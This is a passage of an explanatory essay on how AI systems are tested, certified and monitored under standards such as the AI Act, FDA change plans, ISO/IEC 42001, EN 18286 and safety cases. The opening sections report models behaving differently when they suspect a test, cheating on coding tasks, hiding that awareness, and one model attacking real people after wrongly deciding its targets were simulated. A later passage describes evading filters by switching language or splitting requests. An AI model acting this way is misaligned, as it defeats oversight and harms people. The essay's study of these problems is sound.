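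The 96 percent figure means that testers can't assume the model took the scenario for real use. But the model may have considered that it was being tested without believing it, and the figure alone doesn't show whether it acted differently. The figure would also mean less if the model suspected a test about as often during ordinary work. For example, if it suspected a test in 96 percent of tests and 90 percent of real jobs, it could hardly tell them apart.

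Counting only the cases where a model writes that it is being tested can also understate how often it recognises a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI results for an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72 percent and said so in 11 percent. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing this awareness.

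Evidence about behaviour has to come from comparisons. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave agents a programming task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Adding the line reduced cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, similarly reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

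OpenAI found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The models had to respond properly to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. A model that mistakes a safety test for a puzzle may ignore warnings or restrictions to solve it.

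A model that mistakes real use for a test can also be dangerous. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that the scenario is simulated.

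Since the effect can raise or lower a score, a laboratory can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Good results are also hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in such tests because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

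### Measuring the difference between test and use

Like the European road tests, a standard could limit how much behaviour may differ between test and use. For example, a laboratory could run the same tasks with and without a statement that they are a test, and compare the results. This would take many runs. If a model misbehaves about 10 percent of the time, 1,000 runs of each kind would measure the difference with an uncertainty of about 2.6 percentage points either way, which is too much to enforce a limit of two points. With 10,000 runs of each kind, the uncertainty falls to about 0.8 points.

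However, a small difference would prove little for a model that already suspects a test in nearly every run, because both halves of the experiment would measure the behaviour of a suspicious model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that readings from inside the model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, the report gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse, or by how much.

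OpenAI has proposed deployment simulation, a closer imitation of real use. The company takes past conversations between users and an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue from the same starting point. These conversations give fewer signs of a test because people wrote them for their own purposes. The method is less useful for a provider with no earlier product, and it cannot include requests that users have not yet made.

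Comparing test results with what the model does after release, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is the nearest equivalent to measuring a car on the road. The comparison comes too late to inform the first release decision, but it can show whether to put much trust in a pass on the same test next time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mixture of fixed tests, deployment simulation, monitoring during training and use, and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour.

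### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A pass applies to the version the laboratory tested. A manufacturer that changes a kettle's heating element can usually tell which tests to repeat, but retraining a neural network can affect any of its answers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining can easily meet that description. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. For a program that finds tumours in X-rays, the process might go like this:

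1. The manufacturer describes each planned change, such as retraining the program for one new type of scanner. The program must keep its intended use.
2. It writes a protocol for how it will collect data, retrain the program, test the new version and release it. The protocol might require 500 X-rays with tumours from hospitals that supplied no training data, and sensitivity of at least 90 percent.
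3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one could affect another.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. When the new scanner comes onto the market, the manufacturer retrains the program and runs the agreed test. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. If it fails, users keep the old one.

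A manufacturer that wants to depart from the plan generally has to go back to the FDA. The arrangement suits learning systems well because the manufacturer and the FDA agree on the acceptance limit before anyone knows the result.

The small drops in performance that a plan allows can add up over many updates. If each version's sensitivity can be up to one percentage point lower than the previous version's, a program that started at 90 percent could be at 80 percent after ten updates without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed prevents this. The manufacturer also needs fresh test images, because choosing among many retrained versions by their scores on the same 500 X-rays gradually fits the program to those X-rays.

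### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when somebody substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

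The American and European rules lead to similar results for the X-ray program:

| What changes | FDA, with an approved plan | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining, which passes the planned test | no new submission | no new assessment |
| Unplanned retraining | new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | new assessment if it affects compliance |
| An unplanned new purpose, such as finding tuberculosis | new submission | new assessment |
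| The hospital's scanner or patients, but not the program | no automatic submission | no automatic assessment |

Under the Act, a provider may have to test an unplanned change to find out whether it needs a new assessment. The technical documentation must describe planned changes and the measures that will keep the system compliant. The FDA's guidance outlines a protocol with pass marks; the Act does not prescribe one, but a standard could supply it. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk program takes on the provider's duties.

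A product built on a general-purpose model can also change after testing if the supplier replaces the model with a newer version. A service for checking contracts, for example, might behave differently even though the company selling it hasn't changed its own code. The company can avoid surprises by paying for a fixed version of the model and repeating its tests before switching, as long as the supplier keeps the old version available.

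### What monitoring can catch

The last row of the table describes the hardest case to handle, because nobody has changed the product. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a single evaluation at launch is not enough, but that constantly repeating the full evaluation could cost too much. They propose that standards specify what the provider monitors continuously, what it tests periodically and which changes require a formal reassessment, with the decision rule written in advance.

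For the X-ray program, the provider could automatically record the scanner model, image brightness, patients' ages and the share of images that raise an alarm. The rule might require a new local test when more than 5 percent of images come from an unlisted scanner. Such checks take little work because nobody needs to know the right diagnosis. But if the provider runs 20 checks a week at each of 50 hospitals, and normal variation crosses each limit 5 percent of the time, it will get about 50 false warnings a week.

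Falling accuracy is much harder to see. Suppose a hospital takes 200 X-rays a day, four of which show a tumour, and the program's sensitivity drops from 90 to 80 percent while its specificity stays at 90 percent. The program then misses about 24 tumours a month instead of 12. But the expected number of monthly alarms falls only from 696 to 684, because most alarms are false, and chance alone moves the total by about 25 either way.

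The provider could run the program each month on a fixed set of X-rays with known diagnoses. This would catch a faulty software update but not a change in the patients or scanners. Radiologists could also reread some of the images the program had cleared. A random sample of 500 would contain about one missed tumour before the drop and two after it, too few to show that a drop had occurred. They would have to reread thousands, or wait for later diagnoses to show which patients the program had missed.

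## What is required where a direct test falls short

If a provider would have to reread thousands of X-rays to notice a fall in accuracy, it cannot rely on testing alone to show that its system is safe. Standards writers can also ask for a conventional guard, which limits the damage when the learning system is wrong and which engineers can test by established methods. They can set process requirements, which are rules on how the provider works and what it records. They can also ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

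### Guards and fallbacks

Engineers used guards long before AI safety was a concern. IEC 61508 ranks ways to reduce risk, starting with designing out the danger, then adding guards and protective devices, then informing users. The maker of a food mixer might choose a weaker motor, add a switch that cuts the power when someone lifts the lid, and print a warning in the manual.

The ISO/IEC report on AI in safety equipment, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued, recommends a design that tolerates failures over one that relies only on better AI. A monitor can watch the learning system and, when it detects a problem, switch to a simpler controller or cut the power. A supervisor function can keep the system's outputs within limits. The system can also combine the outputs of several learned models by voting, and the report suggests developing the models with different teams, labelling rules,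 training data and sensors to make shared mistakes less likely.

The benefit depends on how well engineers separate the AI from the safety function, the part of the equipment that keeps people safe. The report sorts AI into usage levels, which matter most for class III, the AI that is hardest to assess:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Methods for class III AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | works inside safety-related equipment | none known to be adequate |
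| B | helps engineers develop such equipment | none known to be adequate |
| C | outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | none known to be adequate |
| D | outside the safety function and unable to affect it | existing standards |

A good enough barrier therefore lets a manufacturer use AI that nobody knows how to assess. The AI may keep learning during use at level D, but must finish learning during development at the other levels.

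The report, published in January 2024, only describes methods. The requirements are due in Part 1 of ISO/IEC TS 22440, the companion to the new edition of IEC 61508. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, Part 1 also covers conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI. Part 2 gives guidance. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for Part 2. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026. National members can still ask for substantial changes at that stage.

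### A speed limiter for a warehouse robot

Suppose a neural network steers a delivery robot around a warehouse and chooses its speed. The manufacturer adds a separate controller with no learned parts and its own laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest object. The controller calculates the highest safe speed and overrides the network whenever the network sets a higher one.

Let *v* be the robot's speed, *t* the controller's reaction time, *a* the braking rate and *w* the speed of a person walking towards the robot. The distance the robot needs is

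*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *w*(*t* + *v*/*a*)

The first term is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and the second is how far it travels while braking. The last is how far the person walks in the meantime. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking at 2 metres per second squared and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the distances are:

| Robot's speed | Robot travels | Person walks | Distance needed |
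|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.40 m | 1.92 m | 3.32 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.12 m | 1.57 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.16 m | 0.72 m | 0.88 m |

If the nearest object is 1.57 metres away, the controller allows 1 metre per second, even if the network requests 2.

A laboratory can test this guard without knowing anything about the network. It replaces the network with a device that always requests full speed, loads the robot to its maximum weight, places objects in its path and measures where the robot stops. A pass holds for any network under the tested conditions, including one the manufacturer retrains later.

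The laboratory also needs far fewer trials. The ISO/IEC report contrasts a stopping function, which a tester can check by repeating the test on site, with a learned function for detecting people, which needs a large database sized to the target failure rate. Fewer trials are enough for the stopping function because each measured distance shows how close the robot came to failing. If 30 stops from full speed average 1.30 metres with a standard deviation of 0.02, the 1.40-metre limit is five standard deviations away. If the tester had recorded just "passed" each time, the 30 results would show only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent.

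However, if somebody is always within 0.9 metres, the guard keeps the robot from going much faster than 0.5 metres per second, and the network's skill at planning fast routes is wasted. The report warns that simple limits can restrict a system so much that it behaves like the limiter. A more refined guard uses a model of the machine's motion to work out which states the machine can still recover from, and intervenes only when it is about to leave them. These calculations also tend to be cautious, because they must allow for the worst case.

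A guard also has to act while a safe stop is still possible. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second cannot stop in time if someone steps out from behind a shelf 1.5 metres ahead. The controller therefore needs a lower speed limit near blind corners, and somebody has to mark those corners on a map.

The network's behaviour still matters when there is a guard. Suppose the guard fails once in every 100,000 times it has to act. If it has to act ten times a day on each of 100 robots, the fleet will have a failure about every 100 days. If a retrained network drives towards people more often and the guard has to act 100 times a day per robot, there will be a failure about every ten days. In the report's scheme, a network that can change how often the safety function has to act is at level C, not D, so it still needs some assessment of its own. The speed limiter also deals with only one danger,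 and a robot that stays within the speed limit can still drop a box on someone or block a fire exit.

### When the guard is also a learning system

A guard against a wrong diagnosis is much harder to build, because no instrument can measure whether a diagnosis is wrong. For the X-ray program, a conventional monitor could reject images of the wrong size or brightness. But according to the ISO/IEC report, such simple limits are unlikely to find gaps in the training data. An X-ray of a child can have ordinary brightness and still be unlike any image the program was trained on. The program's confidence score is also a poor warning, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

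A developer can train a second network to monitor the first for unusual images or doubtful answers, but the monitor needs the same kind of testing as the system it protects. Suppose the X-ray program is wrong about one image in 100, and the monitor catches nine out of ten of those errors. One error per 1,000 images then gets through. But if the two networks tend to fail on the same kinds of image, the monitor may catch only half the errors, and one error per 200 images gets through.

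A tester therefore has to measure the monitor on the program's actual errors, which are scarce. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses no more than a tenth of them, the tester needs about 30 errors, and the monitor must catch them all. If the program makes one error per 100 images, finding 30 errors takes about 3,000 images with reliable diagnoses.

Most harmful text is even harder to test for directly. An engineer can calculate a limit for a robot's collisions with people because the harm depends on a few physical quantities, but the harm a sentence does depends on its meaning, who reads it and what they do next. A filter that blocks the word "kill" stops a question about killing weeds but lets through instructions for poisoning someone that never use the word. A user can also get around the filter by asking in another language or splitting a dangerous request into ten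 questions that are harmless on their own.

A chatbot does have a fallback, since it can refuse to answer, but it is hard to determine when it should. Developers mostly rely on learned filters for this. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that such filters reduced the success rate of attacks on one of its models from 86 to 4.4 percent, using 10,000 test prompts. That is a large improvement, but it is a failure rate on one set of prompts, whereas the speed limiter works for every input.

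Conventional safeguards are more useful when a language model can act as well as write. A company that lets an AI agent book travel can cap its spending at 500 euros in the payment system. Similarly, an agent with no network connection cannot attack other computers. A laboratory can test both barriers by requesting forbidden actions directly, without involving the model. Neither barrier prevents the agent from giving a traveller dangerous advice.

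### What an auditor can check

Where no guard is available, standards often set requirements for the organisation instead. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can adopt it, and an outside body can certify compliance. The organisation writes an AI policy, sets objectives, and assesses risks and possible effects on people. It then compares its safeguards with a list of 38 controls in an annex, and may omit some controls if it records why.

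EN 18286 has a narrower purpose, covering the quality management system that the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard published in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

The draft that went out for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also counts the expectations of customers. Much of the draft's structure resembles ISO/IEC 42001, and its clause on recording corrective actions is identical, but an auditor would look for different things:

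| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | the organisation's own AI policy and objectives | objectives tied to compliance with the AI Act |
| Controls | reasons for including or leaving out each listed control | a documented way to meet every essential requirement |
| Testing | documented measures and criteria | plans with limits or other verifiable measures, and reproducible conditions |
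| Versions | records of the system's development and use | a link from each version on the market to its documents and customers |
| Serious incidents | a plan for telling users about incidents | reports to authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days |

The deadline is shortest for incidents involving critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. A provider has ten days to report a death and 15 to report anything else, and may send an incomplete report first. The duty to report begins once the provider has established a link between the incident and its system, or considers one reasonably plausible. An auditor can compare the dates, but a provider that never investigates complaints properly may never reach that point.

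The testing clause gives an auditor specific things to check. Suppose the test plan for the X-ray program sets a minimum sensitivity of 90 percent and lists the hospitals, scanners and number of images. The company's report gives a result of 91 percent for version 4.2. The auditor can check that the sample was as large as planned and that customers have version 4.2 rather than 4.3, and can ask who approved the result and what training that person had. If the result were 88 percent and the company sold the program anyway, that would be a clear breach.

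An auditor could find everything in order at a company whose plan set the minimum at 70 percent, because the draft requires the provider to write down how it will accept or reject a test result but doesn't set the number. The provider can also use other "suitable and verifiable measures" instead of a number. The draft also requires the system's specifications to be verifiable and its requirements to be complete and unambiguous, which is sensible but difficult when nobody can write down the system's task in full. The separate draft on risk management deals more with what counts as acceptable.

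Some clauses are optional. A provider "should consider" consulting the people whose rights its system may affect, and "can" set up a way for staff to report concerns confidentially. It can skip both and still comply.

General-purpose models also have process requirements. The EU's code of practice makes providers divide responsibility for systemic risk into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published by DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, 2026). Providers must describe the division in their safety framework, give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. An inspector can check whether a named person has each responsibility, and perhaps whether that person has a budget, but culture is much harder to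 inspect. Even the division of responsibilities was unclear enough for the report to include a legal analysis and a detailed checklist.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is meant to explain why people think a product is safe, which an auditor may still not know after checking a hundred documents. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, with an argument for why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

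For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that it will not injure anyone by running into them in a particular warehouse. The argument is that the robot can hurt somebody this way only if it reaches them while moving, and that the guard stops it first. That requires at least these supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The scanner detects anyone within 4 metres | 3,000 approaches by people of different heights, in different clothes, without a miss |
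| The robot stops within 1.4 metres from full speed | 30 measured stops with the heaviest load |
| The network cannot bypass the guard | wiring diagrams and attempts to override it |
| Nobody appears suddenly at close range | a site survey and lower speed limits at blind corners |

A reader can now challenge a specific part of the case, for example by asking whether the manufacturer carried out the 30 stops on a dry floor. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, a robot at full speed needs about 5.9 metres to stop instead of 3.3, which is more than the scanner's 4 metres. The argument would then have to change, even though every test result in the table is correct.

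The ISO/IEC report gives a safety case a similar role for AI in safety equipment. Developers choose properties for each stage, from collecting data to producing outputs, then methods and acceptance limits for those properties. They then have to show, in an overall argument, that the limits are consistent with a general principle for accepting risk, such as that a new system should be at least as good as the one it replaces. This argument can take the form of an assurance case, a broader term that includes safety cases.

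This flexibility suits products that are too varied for one test, but it makes decisions less predictable. A kettle's maker knows that 0.75 milliamperes will pass, whereas the robot's maker knows only that the argument must convince a reviewer.

### Vehicles and frontier models

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. It requires the developer of a driverless car to address a long list of subjects, including unusual road users, maintenance and faults in the machine learning, but it sets no minimum score for driving. An independent assessor checks the case. The developer must also keep measuring whether the claims in the case hold in use. For example, if the developer claims that the car misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000 at night, it needs a way to find out when the rate rises above that.

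UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, combines ordinary test requirements with arguments from the manufacturer that the design is safe. It covers cars that keep their lane on roads such as motorways while the driver attends to something else. The regulation can set limits on physical quantities. At 60 kilometres per hour, for instance, the car normally has to stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front. For dangers that are harder to quantify, the manufacturer must document the hazards and explain how the design deals with them, and the approval authority audits how the manufacturer manages safety. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft combines a safety case, a similar audit, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after sale.

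Researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, largely because nobody can write a complete set of tests for them. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe, even if it tries.
- The model might be able to, but the safeguards around it would prevent it.
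- The model could cause one despite the safeguards, but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

An argument from inability has to show that a model lacks a capability, which is hard to do by testing, and it stops working when the model becomes capable enough. The argument from safeguards is closest to the speed limiter, and is most convincing where the barrier is conventional, such as an agent's lack of access to a network. If the barrier is another language model, the developer has to show that the two do not fail together. An argument that the model behaves well relies on tests that models increasingly recognise as tests, so its evidence is currently the weakest of the first three arguments. An argument that relies on AI advisers depends on whether the advisers are trustworthy.

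A safety case would require a developer to address these difficulties openly, though it would not remove them. For example, a developer that reported a low rate of misbehaviour in 500 simulated offices would also have to explain why it expected the same behaviour in real offices.

### The Nimrod review

A product can be dangerous even when the records and arguments for its safety are in order. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of a type that had been in service for more than 30 years, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably escaped and reached a very hot pipe.

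The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence with QinetiQ, another defence company, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. When BAE Systems presented the work as complete, it had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified. According to the review, careful work would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

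Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long. People who assume this treat the safety case as paperwork and look for evidence that supports what they already believe. A company that wants to release a profitable AI model is tempted to do the same, with more money at stake and usually less time.

Audits of quality management have failed in a comparable way. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that audited PIP's quality system, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008. The EU's Court of Justice recorded that during that period TÜV Rheinland never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. A chemical test of a few implants would probably have exposed the fraud. PIP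 was deceiving its auditors, so the case is weak evidence about honest companies with poor judgement.

Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument at least lets reviewers challenge hidden assumptions. Every test also relies on assumptions. The pneumonia program that scored 93 percent on X-rays from familiar hospitals was useful elsewhere only if other hospitals were similar, and no one could tell that from the score. A safety case for using it in Indiana would have had to state that the hospitals were similar, and a reviewer could have asked for evidence.

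The Nimrod review supports this reply to some extent. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and more the work of the people who operate the equipment. But an assumption is open to challenge only if somebody competent reads the case and has a reason to look for faults. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, and that was evidently not enough. A standard could require reviewers to look for ways the main claim might be false, and require the provider to answer each one in writing. It could also require the reviewers to repeat some of the tests, so that they do not depend entirely on the provider's evidence.

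### Whether these requirements reduce harm

The evidence is best for guards, because a laboratory can directly measure whether a robot stops before it reaches a person. A laboratory can't measure the effect of a policy or an argument that way, so researchers have to compare organisations that adopt a standard with similar ones that do not.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied the effects of ISO 9001 using nearly 1,000 companies in California. Injury rates fell slightly at companies that adopted the standard, but total injury costs did not. This is only indirect evidence for AI, because the study measured injuries to workers rather than harm from products, and ISO 9001 is not a safety standard. Still, it suggests that regulators should not expect good management records alone to improve safety much.

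EN 18286 is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on harm. The incident reports it requires could eventually provide data, but comparing providers will be difficult because one that is good at finding and reporting incidents may appear more dangerous than one that misses them. Researchers will need hospital records or other sources that do not depend on the provider.

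## Who sets the acceptance limit

An auditor can check that a company kept to its own acceptance limit, but the check is of little use if the company chose a bad limit. The AI Act does not set a specific one. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the instructions for use must declare the level and the metrics. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are defined beforehand and appropriate to the intended purpose. A probabilistic threshold is an acceptance limit on a rate, such as a sensitivity of at least 90 percent.

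Setting the limit before testing stops a provider from choosing one to fit the result. But the provider can still choose a lenient limit, because Article 9 does not specify who sets it or how strict it must be.

### A hiring program with a 20 percent gap

Suppose a company sells a program that scores job applications from 0 to 100. Men average 70 and women average 56, which is 20 percent lower. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that a consistent gap of this size could trigger an investigation.

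The gap itself is easy to measure. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15, a test with 1,000 men and 1,000 women gives the gap to within about 2 percentage points. What the gap means is harder to say, partly because employers decide how to use the scores. If scores follow a bell curve and an employer invites everyone above a cut-off to an interview, the results are:

| Cut-off | Men invited | Women invited | Women's rate as a share of men's |
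|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| 50 | 91% | 66% | 72% |
| 70 | 50% | 18% | 35% |

The program is the same in every row, so a limit on its average scores would not control how many women get an interview.

The gap may exist because the men who applied had more relevant experience, or because the program learned from the decisions of managers who preferred men. A tester could compare only men and women with similar qualifications, but would have to decide whether, for example, an unbroken career counts as a qualification. Fairness metrics can also conflict, so someone must choose which one the limit applies to.

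### What the draft risk management standard requires

The European standard meant to fill in Article 9 is prEN 18228. CEN and CENELEC sent it out for public comment in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and defines risk by the probability of harm and its severity. For the hiring program, the process might go like this:

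1. The company's management adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the company sets its criteria. Suppose it decides that the average scores of equally qualified men and women may differ by no more than 10 percent. It also writes a risk management plan and opens a file for the records.
2. The company describes the program's intended purpose and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. It intends the scores to help recruiters decide which applications to read first, but some employers will reject everyone below 60 without reading anything.
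3. It identifies hazards and works out how each could lead to harm. The hazard might be training data from biased managers. The program learns to mark down career breaks, an employer relies on the score, and a qualified woman loses the chance of a job.
4. It estimates how probable and how severe that harm is, and compares the risk with its criteria.
5. It tests the program according to a written plan, possibly with real employers as well as in the laboratory. Suppose the test finds that equally qualified women score 20 percent lower.
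6. It reduces the risk, following a set order of preference among possible measures, and verifies that they work. Retraining the program without information on career breaks might raise the women's average from 56 to 64. The gap is now about 9 percent, which meets the criterion.
7. It evaluates all the remaining risks together, reviews the whole process, and continues to collect information after the program goes on sale.

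If the company had set its limit at 25 percent in the first step, it could have sold the original version without retraining it. The draft requires "objective criteria", but its scope clause states that it "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The company is not completely free to choose its limit, because providers must take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the draft defines as what people currently accept as good practice. A 25 percent limit would be hard to defend if competitors' programs all had gaps below 5 percent. But if most hiring programs had gaps of around 20 percent, the state of the art would be little help to applicants. The draft also has annexes on fundamental rights and on the evidence behind acceptability criteria, but these are informative, meaning they explain the requirements without adding any.

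Medical device makers have worked this way for years. Their risk management standard, ISO 14971, also requires manufacturers to set criteria but doesn't specify acceptable levels. However, other documents give many of the numbers, as the HIV specification does, and an outside body checks the riskier products. Hiring software has no comparable set of numbers. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that many providers will also do their own conformity assessment. A provider of hiring software could therefore choose the limit, run the test and judge the result.

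The text of prEN 18228 may still change considerably. Its companion on quality management, EN 18286, failed its first vote and received 1,288 comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. EN 18286 was ready for publication about six months later.

### What happened to the standard on accuracy

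A separate series, prEN 18229, is supposed to detail the requirements of Article 15. In February 2026 it had two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. ETUC reported that the working group's final version of Part 2 was about to go to the European Commission, the last step before public comment.

The committee then divided the series again. In March, Serbia's standards institute registered a third part, which ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026) describes as covering transparency and human oversight. By May, Part 1 covered only logging, as the title of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows, although that month's draft of prEN 18228 still cites Part 1 by its old title. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), which Luxembourg's standards authorities published in July, lists Part 2 as transparency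 and Part 3 as human oversight, with no part for accuracy or robustness.

Both subjects came back on 4 August as separate projects:

| Part | Subject | Latest stage on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | draft out for public comment from May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft listed for January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | project registered on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
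| 5 | Robustness | project registered on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

The accuracy dates come from *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of DIN, the German standards body, and the robustness dates come from DIN's page on Part 5. The page on Part 2 is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract is about transparency. DIN published the draft on human oversight for comment in August.

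None of these notices explains the division. The most likely reason is time, since the Commission had complained about delays, and with smaller parts the committee can finish logging without waiting for agreement on accuracy. Accuracy and robustness may also have been the hardest subjects to settle, since they went from a nearly finished draft to two new projects.

Part 4 will probably not contain an acceptance limit for the hiring program. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its scope as "not specific to any particular sector", so the same text has to suit hiring programs, exam graders and X-ray software. A separate draft on bias, prEN 18283, is more relevant. ETUC says it defines measures of bias and requirements for assessing and treating it. The draft covers bias that the provider or the user organisation did not intend, in line with their specifications for the system,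 so part of the judgement would again depend on what the provider wrote down.

### Five possible answers

If the provider should not be the only one to choose, there are several other candidates. For the hiring program, they would work roughly as follows:

| Who sets the limit | What the limit might apply to | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | whichever gap the provider decides to measure | an authority that finds the criteria inadequate |
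| The European standards committee | average scores on a prescribed set of applications | anyone during public comment, later the European Parliament or a member state |
| Legislators, regulators and judges | the effect on the people who applied to a particular employer | a rejected applicant, in court |
| A standards committee for recruitment | scores and invitations for each type of job | the same people as for the European committee |
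| The European Commission | a gap that the Commission defines for hiring programs | member states, or a party to a court case |

In all five cases, a rejected applicant could sue the employer for discrimination. But the applicant would have a better chance of winning with access to the test results, and the employer could cite any official limit that the program had met.

### The case for a number in the standard

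The main argument for a numerical limit is legal certainty. Some standards organisations had doubted that the EU should use product safety law for AI at all if the tests were subjective. The European Commission wrote that its focus in standardisation is to ensure legal certainty, in reply to questions sent in September 2025 by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

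The Commission reviews finished standards against a checklist. Under it, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and allow objective verification. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. When the Commission reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

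prEN 18228 fits this checklist poorly. Two companies could sell identical hiring programs, choose acceptance limits of 10 and 25 percent, and reach opposite verdicts. The draft also places requirements on the company, in clauses on management responsibilities and the competence of personnel. The Commission can hardly reject the draft for those clauses alone, since Article 9 itself requires a risk management system, but it could reasonably ask for more guidance on choosing the limit.

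If a standard set a 10 percent limit on a prescribed set of applications, both companies would know which limit applied. They could test the program before launch, and an authority could repeat the test. However, the companies could pass the test without treating applicants fairly. An employer with a high cut-off could still turn away far more women than men, and the prescribed applications might not resemble those that employers receive.

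### The case against letting standards committees decide

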